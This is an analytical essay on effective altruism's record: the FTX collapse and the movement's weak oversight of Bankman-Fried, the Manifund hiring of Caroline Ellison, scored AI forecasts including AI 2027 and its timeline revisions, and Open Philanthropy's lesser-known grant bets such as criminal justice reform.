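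MacAskill's main worry was that Bankman-Fried might not keep his promise to donate. MacAskill had met other rich people who talked about giving and then kept their money. The worry was sensible, but it led him to check whether Bankman-Fried was generous, when the movement also needed to know where the money came from.

### What forecasters and investors missed

Forecasters did not expect the collapse either. In early 2022, about 40 people on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer's funds that year. A 1% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but these forecasters seem to have given too little weight to past failures of crypto exchanges.

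In 2013 the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin studied 40 Bitcoin exchanges and found that 18 of them, or 45%, had already closed. FTX was far bigger and better funded than those, and an exchange can close without losing anyone's money, so 45% would have been far too high an estimate for FTX. Even so, that history makes an estimate as low as 1% hard to justify. A forecaster who thought FTX had a 5% chance of failing each year would have expected it to survive, but would also have put the chance of failure within three years at 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is more than enough to justify a plan for losing the money.

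Professional investors did no better. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, wrote off more than $210 million, and a Canadian teachers' pension fund lost $95 million. MacAskill and the former Alameda staff he knew took comfort from such backers because they assumed the investors had examined FTX carefully.

This excuses the leaders for missing the theft but not for depending on FTX so heavily, because the investors had far less to lose relative to their size. Sequoia said that its main FTX holding made up less than 3% of the capital in the fund that bought it. Venture capitalists expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes to pay for the rest, so they can check each one lightly. Effective altruists had more than a third of their expected money in FTX, so they needed to be much more careful than Sequoia, but they relied on Sequoia's checks.

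### Crypto without Bankman-Fried

Some people in this circle also spotted crypto very early as an investment. In January 2018 Scott Alexander looked back at their record in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*. Two frequent contributors to the LessWrong forum had been among the first people to deal with Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. The forum's first post about making money from Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a bitcoin cost 91 cents, and the writer Gwern Branwen thought the price might one day pass $10,000.

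The argument for buying Bitcoin was the kind these readers claimed to understand. Bitcoin would probably fail, but ten coins cost less than a meal and would be worth a fortune if it succeeded. By the time Alexander wrote, ten coins were worth more than $100,000, yet only a small minority of the forum's readers had made much money. Many had read the argument, and perhaps agreed with it, but never got round to buying.

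A few people on the forum saw Bitcoin's potential, but most of their readers failed to act, which is the reverse of what Alexander later praised in his essay on COVID-19. The forum still showed better foresight than most investors, and this belongs in the record even though it did little for the world.

Bankman-Fried's fortune is almost no evidence for or against that foresight. He began by exploiting price differences between markets, which would have worked whether or not Bitcoin had a future. Effective altruists could have been right about either Bitcoin or him and wrong about the other.

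Crypto was a risky source of donations, but not a uniquely corrupt one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, and no scandal comparable to FTX's followed. But Ben Delo, a crypto billionaire who had worked with Open Philanthropy on his giving, pleaded guilty in February 2022 to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering at his exchange, though Trump pardoned him in 2025. The offence was much less serious than stealing from customers, but effective altruists should have taken it as a warning of how weak controls could be in this industry.

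A charity can protect itself against falling prices by selling donated tokens at once, or by asking a donor to fund an independent endowment before anyone makes plans that depend on it. Neither precaution would have solved the problem with FTX, because a court may order a charity to return money that a donor stole, however safely the charity has invested it.

### The costs

FTX's customers suffered far more than the movement did. Some lost access to most of their savings. A bankruptcy plan approved in October 2024 promised most customers about 118% of what they were owed, but it valued their claims at prices from when FTX failed. A customer who had held one bitcoin would get roughly $20,000, although a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time the judge approved the plan.

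The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and said the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or left other jobs. Others had received their money and had to decide whether to keep it. Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

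Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in December 2023 to pay the bankrupt FTX almost $27 million, equal to everything it had received from the company and its foundation in 2022. Britain's charity regulator had also opened an inquiry, and several leaders stayed quiet for more than a year on lawyers' advice. MacAskill says he spent much of 2023 writing and rewriting posts about FTX that he could not publish.

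New Giving What We Can pledges fell from about 1,600 in 2022 to about 600 in 2023. They have since recovered, and more than 10,000 people have now pledged in total. FTX was probably not the only reason for the fall. MacAskill published a bestselling book in August 2022 with an enormous publicity campaign, so pledges were unusually high that year, and the fall would be smaller if measured from a more ordinary year.

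The damage to the movement's reputation has lasted longer. Four years after the collapse, Scharpf still used Bankman-Fried as her leading example of how Silicon Valley excuses reckless money-making with talk of altruism. Even unfair criticism does harm, because a young researcher or a government official may avoid the movement's ideas so as not to be associated with it.

### The Anthropic shares

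One of Bankman-Fried's investments turned out very well. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that he put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, which later shrank as the company raised more money. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei, who shared his concern about powerful AI.

The administrators who took over FTX sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for a total of about $1.34 billion. The buyers included the Ford Foundation and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer. Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the stake was worth around $35 billion, which was about 70 times what Bankman-Fried had paid and more than four times what his customers had lost. He complained to the *New York Times* that the administrators should not have sold.

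FTX's customers had a right to their money in November 2022, so it is no defence that the company might have recovered if everyone had been patient. Nobody could have sold a large stake in Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, quickly enough to pay them. The administrators were right not to gamble by keeping the shares. If Anthropic had failed, people who had already lost their savings would have borne the loss.

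The courts rejected the same argument. Bankman-Fried said on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and would eventually have covered everyone's losses. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. At sentencing, Kaplan compared him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can now pay it back.

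Selection is also a problem, because FTX and Alameda made several hundred investments and admirers remember this one for how much money it made. The investment suggests that Bankman-Fried understood how important AI would become. But the movement already gets credit for being right about AI, and this investment doesn't earn it more credit for deciding to trust him.

### Why they misjudged him

Explanations of the scandal often don't separate why Bankman-Fried stole from why other people failed to protect themselves. The usual first explanation for the theft is naive maximising, or pursuing the largest expected benefit without enough regard for rules, trust or the chance of ruin.

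In a public interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it has grown by about 22%. But the chance that the world survives all ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840, and the expected value grows only because the world would then be 1,024 times as valuable.

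Someone who thinks like this may well gamble with a company, but that doesn't show that philosophy caused the fraud. MacAskill blames arrogance and thinks that success corrupted Bankman-Fried. Bernard Madoff ran an even larger fraud without any theory about maximising the good. Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, but he had deceived so many people that even this admission is weak evidence.

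The philosophy probably did more to affect how others heard the warnings. Effective altruists admired people who took big risks for a large expected benefit, and their biggest funder had said for years that much of the best philanthropy fails. People who think this way can mistake recklessness for ambition. But a foundation loses only its own money when a risky grant fails, and former staff were warning about someone who managed other people's money.

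Deference made this worse. The former Alameda staff trusted FTX partly because famous investors had backed it, and effective altruists were reassured by both the investors and the former staff. All of these groups were relying heavily on FTX's apparent success, some of which Bankman-Fried was producing by fraud, so their judgments that he was trustworthy were less independent than they looked.

Of the explanations, weak oversight reflects worst on the leaders. Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's foundation while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures' American arm, and MacAskill advised the Future Fund while sitting on the British board. They had to judge a donor whose money paid for work they cared about and for organisations they helped to govern. Nobody was responsible for investigating him, and people with small pieces of worrying information had no obvious place to report them.

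Ordinary deception is enough to explain why almost nobody saw the theft. But the movement also had no plan for losing its second-largest donor, even though it prided itself on planning for unlikely disasters. Deception cannot explain that failure. Deference and weak oversight explain it much better, and both could easily recur with an honest donor.

### Reforms and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

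Effective Ventures paid a law firm to investigate its ties to FTX. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a short summary that did not explain in detail what leaders had done with the earlier complaints. A former member of its American board later called for a wider public investigation, which has not happened.

The largest reform was to break up Effective Ventures. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can moved towards being separate organisations with their own boards, so that a scandal at one would be less likely to endanger the others. MacAskill and Beckstead gave up their board seats. A small group of effective altruists also studied how the movement's organisations could better handle whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. Nobody can force independent charities to follow such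 advice, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many do.

Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison in 2026 tested how much had changed. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), the fundraising platform's own account, confirms the hire that Jacobin reported. Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and served time in prison, began a work trial on 13 July and took a full-time job on 10 August. She helps build Manifund's funding platform and researches how to direct donations well, which is a broader role than the administrative one Jacobin describes.

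Austin Chen, who announced the hire, believes in redemption and says Ellison has admitted her faults and helped creditors recover their money. He also says she is good at the work. For example, she built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. These are respectable reasons to give someone a second chance.

The way Manifund did it is harder to defend. For two months Ellison dealt with users under the name "Carol", so donors did not know that someone convicted of a huge financial fraud was working on the platform. Chen apologised for compromising on transparency but said he still endorsed the decision. He also wrote that he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into the movement and the conference where he met his wife.

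One reader asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Another, Cate Hall, said the hire showed "truly terrible judgment" and would harm other effective altruist organisations too. Their objections suggest that many people in the movement now take reputational risk seriously. But the decision looks uncomfortably familiar, because personal loyalty and admiration for someone's talent again came before telling the people whose money was involved.

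The reforms have done least to reduce the movement's dependence on a few fortunes. Coefficient Giving still provides a very large share of its money, and much of the new wealth that effective altruists hope to attract is in Anthropic shares. Anthropic is a public company with audited accounts, so it is much less likely than FTX to be hiding stolen deposits. But its share price could still fall by half in a bad year, and a charity that had already spent the expected donations would be in trouble even without any fraud.

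## How accurate the community's scored forecasts have been

It is much easier to judge a forecast with a date and a probability than to settle whether effective altruists were right to worry about AI. Members of the movement and people close to it have made many such forecasts, mostly about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

Forecasters usually grade these predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

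In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, both very poor. If no AI system had reached it by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01, with the superforecasters slightly ahead. One question is very little evidence of anyone's skill, so researchers average the scores over many.

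### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

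The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster ended with 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. The experts' forecasts are a rough stand-in for effective altruists' views, because about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

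| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong about AI, but they did not do well either. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because a model that is much better at reasoning will probably improve on all of them.

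Experts erred in the other direction on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. These were different experts from the ones who answered the AI questions, but the pattern suggests that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when progress is rapid.

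Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people more worried about AI were no more accurate than those less worried. The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks was close to zero for every risk the institute examined. These results are therefore almost no help in deciding whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk, and superforecasters lose some of the authority they might have claimed from their earlier records.

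Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The tournament supports MacAskill's case for taking steep trends seriously, but much of that support comes from the performance of a rule that anyone could program.

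### What AI researchers expected

The best-known mainstream comparison is a series of surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, who poll researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. They ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. In 2022, the date was still about 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the survey had 2,778 respondents and the date was 2047.

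In a single year, the researchers' forecasts moved 13 years closer to those of the people who worried early about AI. This reflects poorly on the earlier surveys, since the trends behind those models had been visible for some time. The shift does not show that the early worriers have the right date, because machines that can do everything do not exist yet.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. If most AI researchers had not thought hard about the subject, as Karnofsky concluded, then forecasting better than a poll of them shows little skill.

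### Forecasts for 2025

A harder test is to compare people who already follow AI closely. In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI's progress in 2025, and 421 did. Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years at Open Philanthropy, came third. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the effective altruist research group Rethink Priorities, came 14th. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

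This group's median forecasts of benchmark scores were good. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecast was 88% and the best model scored 81%. For a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

The group did worse on effects outside the laboratory. It expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which the group had given only a 30% chance. The group overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure of.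 For revenue, those ranges contained the right answer only 58% of the time, which shows overconfidence. For the software test, they contained it 87% of the time, so they could have been slightly narrower.

Matthews is right that Cotra and Wildeford did very well, but they were competing mostly against people who shared their outlook. Their high rank is good evidence of their judgement compared with others who take AI seriously, and much weaker evidence that this outlook is more accurate than a sceptic's. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The group expecting them later forecast benchmarks slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores will not translate into machines that can run a company.

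### Errors in both directions

The errors in Cotra's forecasts and three other well-known sets are mixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund and OpenAI before June 2024, when he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and later led the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The table draws on Cotra's review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence; *How did Leopold do* (2026) and Matthews for Aschenbrenner; Kokotajlo's interview with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*; and Lifland and Kokotajlo's self-assessment (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

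| Forecast | Expected too much | Expected too little |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | Most benchmark scores; public concern about AI | Revenue of three AI companies: about $17 billion a year, against $30.5 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, against at most $60 billion in March | Investment in AI infrastructure in 2026: $520 billion, against $650–700 billion |
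| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda; new chip factories; AI trained on video games | Regular chatbot users in 2026: hundreds of millions, against more than a billion |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Coding benchmark: 85% by mid-2025, against 74.5%; how soon OpenAI would be worth $500 billion | OpenAI's revenue: $18 billion a year, against about $20 billion |

The community's scored forecasts do not fit the common accusation that it exaggerates everything. On AI companies' revenue, Cotra guessed far too low, while Aschenbrenner, looking further ahead, guessed too high. His error may have been smaller than it looks, because revenue had grown about 4.8-fold in 2025, and at that rate $60 billion in March would become about $89 billion by the end of June. Cotra's error may also have been smaller, since the 2024 starting figure she got from the survey was probably too low.

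Cotra also published forecasts for 2026 and reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had chosen five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five harder ones that it probably would not. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad, which was one of the five easier tasks. She had given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She thought this had come true in spirit, though perhaps not literally, because AI agents still explained their results poorly.

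No AI was close to being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo

Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to score because it is too early to judge its most important predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sorts his claims into eight and rates three as on track: rapid gains in ability, steady growth in effective computing power, and enormous investment. It rates one as wrong, his claim that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The other four, including AGI by 2027 and an American government project to build it,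 were still undecided.

The one clear failure among the eight forecasts matters more than the count suggests. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its laboratories' secrets so that China could not catch up, which makes much less sense if anyone can download a similar model a few months later. One reader replied that the gap was still large enough to sustain an arms race. Either way, he predicted the technology better than he predicted who would have it. Both assessments of his essay relied heavily on Claude to gather and weigh the evidence, so they are useful summaries but not careful audits.

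Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the most impressive forecast in this group. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described language models turning into chatbots, then writing notes to themselves to reach better answers, then working as agents. He got the order right and was close on most of the dates. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of about 35 claims completely correct. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact number is unreliable.

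His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. By the same grading, seven of his nine claims about 2022 were completely correct, compared with five of ten about 2023 and seven of sixteen about 2024. His claims about technology were more accurate than those about society. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate worlds for liberals and conservatives by 2026. He now says he was probably wrong, though he thinks AI's effect on public debate is hard to measure.

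Kokotajlo also offered the essay as one plausible story and did not give each claim a probability, so it has no Brier score. A writer who says that many things might happen can get credit for the ones that do. The best defence of the essay is that he was much more specific than he needed to be, and hardly anyone else was describing this sequence in 2021.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a near future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, when more data arrived. Another way of averaging would have given 75–84%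 in February, but they thought it was a worse guide. They also admitted an error in a graph they had published with the scenario.

Their forecasts then moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the group's dates had become only slightly earlier, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident.

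Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because AI was doing some of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

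So a scenario that had looked too fast in February looked five months too slow by November. Events with a 4% chance do happen, and the forecasters deserve credit for saying plainly that their model had failed. But the November update is a new forecast, and it cannot count as a success until somebody builds such a system. METR's estimate is also uncertain, as METR considered any true figure between 1.3 and 3 plausible. And the estimate is not fully independent confirmation, because Cotra works at METR and the people on both sides belong to the same small circle.

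### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

Open Philanthropy's staff forecast less dramatic outcomes of grants, such as whether a new organisation would hire a research director within a year. In 2022 Javier Prieto, who worked there, published a study of the 743 predictions that had come due. They came true about as often as the staff had estimated, except for those given a chance of 90% or more, which came true less often than estimated.

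Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of about 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still get a mediocre score. Someone who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and her forecasts do not distinguish good grants from bad ones. The staff were fairly well calibrated, but their forecasts did little to separate the grants that would succeed from those that would not.

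Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better than they were. Most of the predictions were about whether a grantee would do what it planned, and a grantee could reach every milestone on a problem that turned out not to matter.

### From one year to ten

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, has spent about 40 years testing how well people predict political events. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he says that the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on questions such as whether Greece will leave the eurozone. He says they did this across hundreds of events, although many clever people had told him that such events were unique and couldn't be given meaningful probabilities.

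Most of those questions resolved within about a year. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In a 2023 paper, he and three colleagues examined forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster over time for forecasts about borders.

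This is mildly encouraging for effective altruists. People who closely follow AI did somewhat better than generalists over three years, so they may keep some of that advantage over ten. But Tetlock's team chose slow-moving subjects, where predicting little change is usually safe. AI is changing quickly, and a small error about its pace can become a very large one within a decade.

Forecasting tournaments also give participants a list of questions, but Karnofsky had no such list in 2015. Someone can be excellent at estimating next year's benchmark scores and still overlook a problem that no benchmark measures.

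Scenario writing comes closer to testing that ability. Kokotajlo told Collier that he wondered what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to answer, only because his story had reached the point where people were talking to them every day. Almost nobody was asking these questions in 2021, but by 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft were arguing about them in public. Kokotajlo was partly wrong about the answer, since he expected competition for customers to shape what chatbots say about themselves more than it has. But he had found a good question five years early, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

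Even a perfect forecast of events would not tell a donor whether the future would be worse if nobody worked on a problem. Anyone who calls a problem neglected and worth funding is claiming that it would be, but nobody can observe both futures. Tetlock compares this kind of reasoning to a medical trial in which the doctors make up the control group's results. He finds that people usually imagine whatever alternative history supports what they already believed.

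Short-range accuracy still matters, because a group that repeatedly misjudged next year's AI would be a poor guide to the next decade. This community has not done that. Long-range forecasts, however, take years to test. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of transformative AI runs to 2036, and someone who makes ten-year forecasts will get only three or four rounds of feedback in a career. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

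## The bets usually left out, and how much a few successes can show

People mostly argue about effective altruists' bets on AI, pandemics, digital sentience and FTX, but the community has also considered about a hundred other causes and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a few of them. Any judgment of the well-known successes has to count these other causes too.

### From forum posts to serious money

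The longest list of candidates is *Big List of Cause Candidates* (2020) by Nuño Sempere, a forecaster at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Sempere searched 4,077 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum for phrases such as "new cause" and listed about 100 candidates, including painkillers for farm animals, cryonics, vote swapping, research into falling in love on purpose, and getting rid of email. One writer wanted regulators to approve an old antibiotic for heart attacks, which would supposedly save 400,000 American lives a year for a single payment of $25 million, though commenters pointed out that the estimate seemed to rest on one study of 21 pigs.

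Hardly any of these were bets, because often nothing happened beyond a post and some replies. Some writers even ended up arguing against their own idea, including one who found air purifiers about a hundred times less cost-effective than the best charities.

Sempere and his colleague Ozzie Gooen thought they might later forecast which cause candidates would still look promising after rigorous research. Such forecasts would have been very useful because they would have recorded the community's expectations before anyone knew the results. But the spreadsheet in which Sempere rated each cause's promise became messy, and he abandoned it (Sempere 2023, *Interim Update on QURI’s Work on EA Cause Area Candidates*).

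Funders' investigations are closer to real bets. GiveWell lists more than 20 brief early reviews for what became Open Philanthropy, on subjects including software patents, organ donation, traffic safety and volcanic eruptions. Most of the subjects never became major programmes.

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Berger ranked the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on. Biosecurity came first, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second, and AI third. He expected AI to get less money than the other two. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who were not worried. Karnofsky added a note that he rated AI considerably higher.

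By early 2015, according to an Open Philanthropy update, AI had risen to share second place with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. Geoengineering never became one of the funder's main programmes. Open Philanthropy made at least one grant for work on storms, of $493,425 over three years (*University of Cape Town — Geomagnetics Research*, 2016), a tiny fraction of what it now spends on AI.

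The 2014 ranking is better evidence than anyone's memory, and it supports modest praise. Berger looked at about ten dangers and put pandemics and AI in his top three. But a reader in 2014 would not have guessed that AI would become the funder's defining bet.

Berger's rejections should count too. He passed over asteroids partly because NASA had already tracked 93% of the nearby ones large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Turning down a problem that others are handling well is good judgement, even if it earns little recognition.

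The table sorts some lesser-known bets that went beyond discussion. The three successes and the gene-drive work come from Coefficient Giving's short account of its own hits and misses, published in November 2025. The figure for kept pledges is from *Seven philanthropic wins*.

| Outcome | Bet | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken up widely | Campaigns against caging hens | Large grants from 2016 | More than 2,700 companies made pledges; by 2024 they had kept 89% of those due by 2023 |
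| Taken up widely | Making it legal to build more housing | First major funder of the movement | Big zoning reforms in California and New York City |
| Taken up widely | Machine learning for designing proteins | Large grants from 2017 | David Baker, who led the work, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| Dropped | US criminal justice reform | More than $130 million, then about $50 million on leaving | Became an independent organisation in 2021 |
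| Dropped | US economic policy that puts jobs first | Much of a $26 million programme | The funder turned to Europe after 2021 |
| Failed | Incubators for longtermist projects | Mostly staff time | Nearly all failed to get started |
| Still open | Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, against malaria | Research grants | Better science, but no lives saved yet |
| Still open | Ways to feed people after a global catastrophe | A dedicated charity, ALLFED | No catastrophe has tested them |

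Coefficient Giving picked the three successes itself, so they are weak evidence of how often its bets succeed. The bets were also contrarian in different ways. For example, economists had long blamed zoning rules for high rents, so the housing bet went against prevailing political opinion more than expert opinion.

### What the dropped bets cost

Criminal justice reform is the largest bet that admirers rarely mention. Robinson and Berger (2021) write in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that the funder left mainly because GiveWell's top charities could do more good with the same money. They also credit the programme with attracting other donors and contributing to some notable wins.

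In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) puts total spending on the cause at $199.6 million between 2013 and 2021 and argues that Open Philanthropy could have seen the problem sooner. In mid-2019, Open Philanthropy published a post explaining that GiveWell's charities were increasingly hard to beat. Over the following months, it made several of its biggest criminal justice grants.

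By Sempere's rough estimates, a year of healthy life costs about $245 through malaria nets and about $8,160 through trying to change the whole American prison system. At those prices, $199.6 million would buy about 815,000 healthy years through nets and about 24,000 through reform. The gap is probably less certain than it looks, because Sempere left out the effects on crime and the money that governments save by holding fewer prisoners. He also thought narrower projects, such as closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, might be almost ten times better than systemic reform. But in 2020 the head of the programme said that Open Philanthropy itself estimated reform to be only a quarter as valuable as the top charities.

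A bet that a funder later drops can therefore be expensive even if it does some good. Open Philanthropy learned from this one and changed course, which many foundations fail to do, but it took about two years to act on its own analysis.

Other bets may have done harm by succeeding. Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* describes grants meant to make governments and central banks give more weight to unemployment. One grantee was Fed Up, a campaign to influence the US Federal Reserve. Open Philanthropy judged the campaign relatively unlikely to change monetary policy, but thought the benefits would be very large if it did (*Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2016)*, 2016). *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy* argues that the grants made in 2021 did help to loosen policy, just before inflation rose too far. Many other forces were pushing in the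 same direction, so the grants' share of the blame is very hard to estimate.

### Three successes out of how many?

An invented example shows how much the missing bets matter. Suppose a community skilled at spotting neglected problems is correct on 50% of the problems it flags, and an unskilled one is correct on 20%. A success is 2.5 times as likely if the community is skilled (0.5 ÷ 0.2), and a failure is 0.625 times as likely (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Taking the matching number for each bet and multiplying them all together gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the whole record favours skill.

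| Record | Arithmetic | What it favours | Chance of skill, for someone who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 bets | 2.5³ = 15.6 | Skill, by about 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 successes in 6 bets | 2.5³ × 0.625³ = 3.8 | Skill, by about 4 to 1 | 79% |
| 3 successes in 12 bets | 2.5³ × 0.625⁹ = 0.23 | No skill, by about 4 to 1 | 19% |

The successes are the same in every row, so an admirer who remembers three bets and a critic who remembers twelve could reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact.

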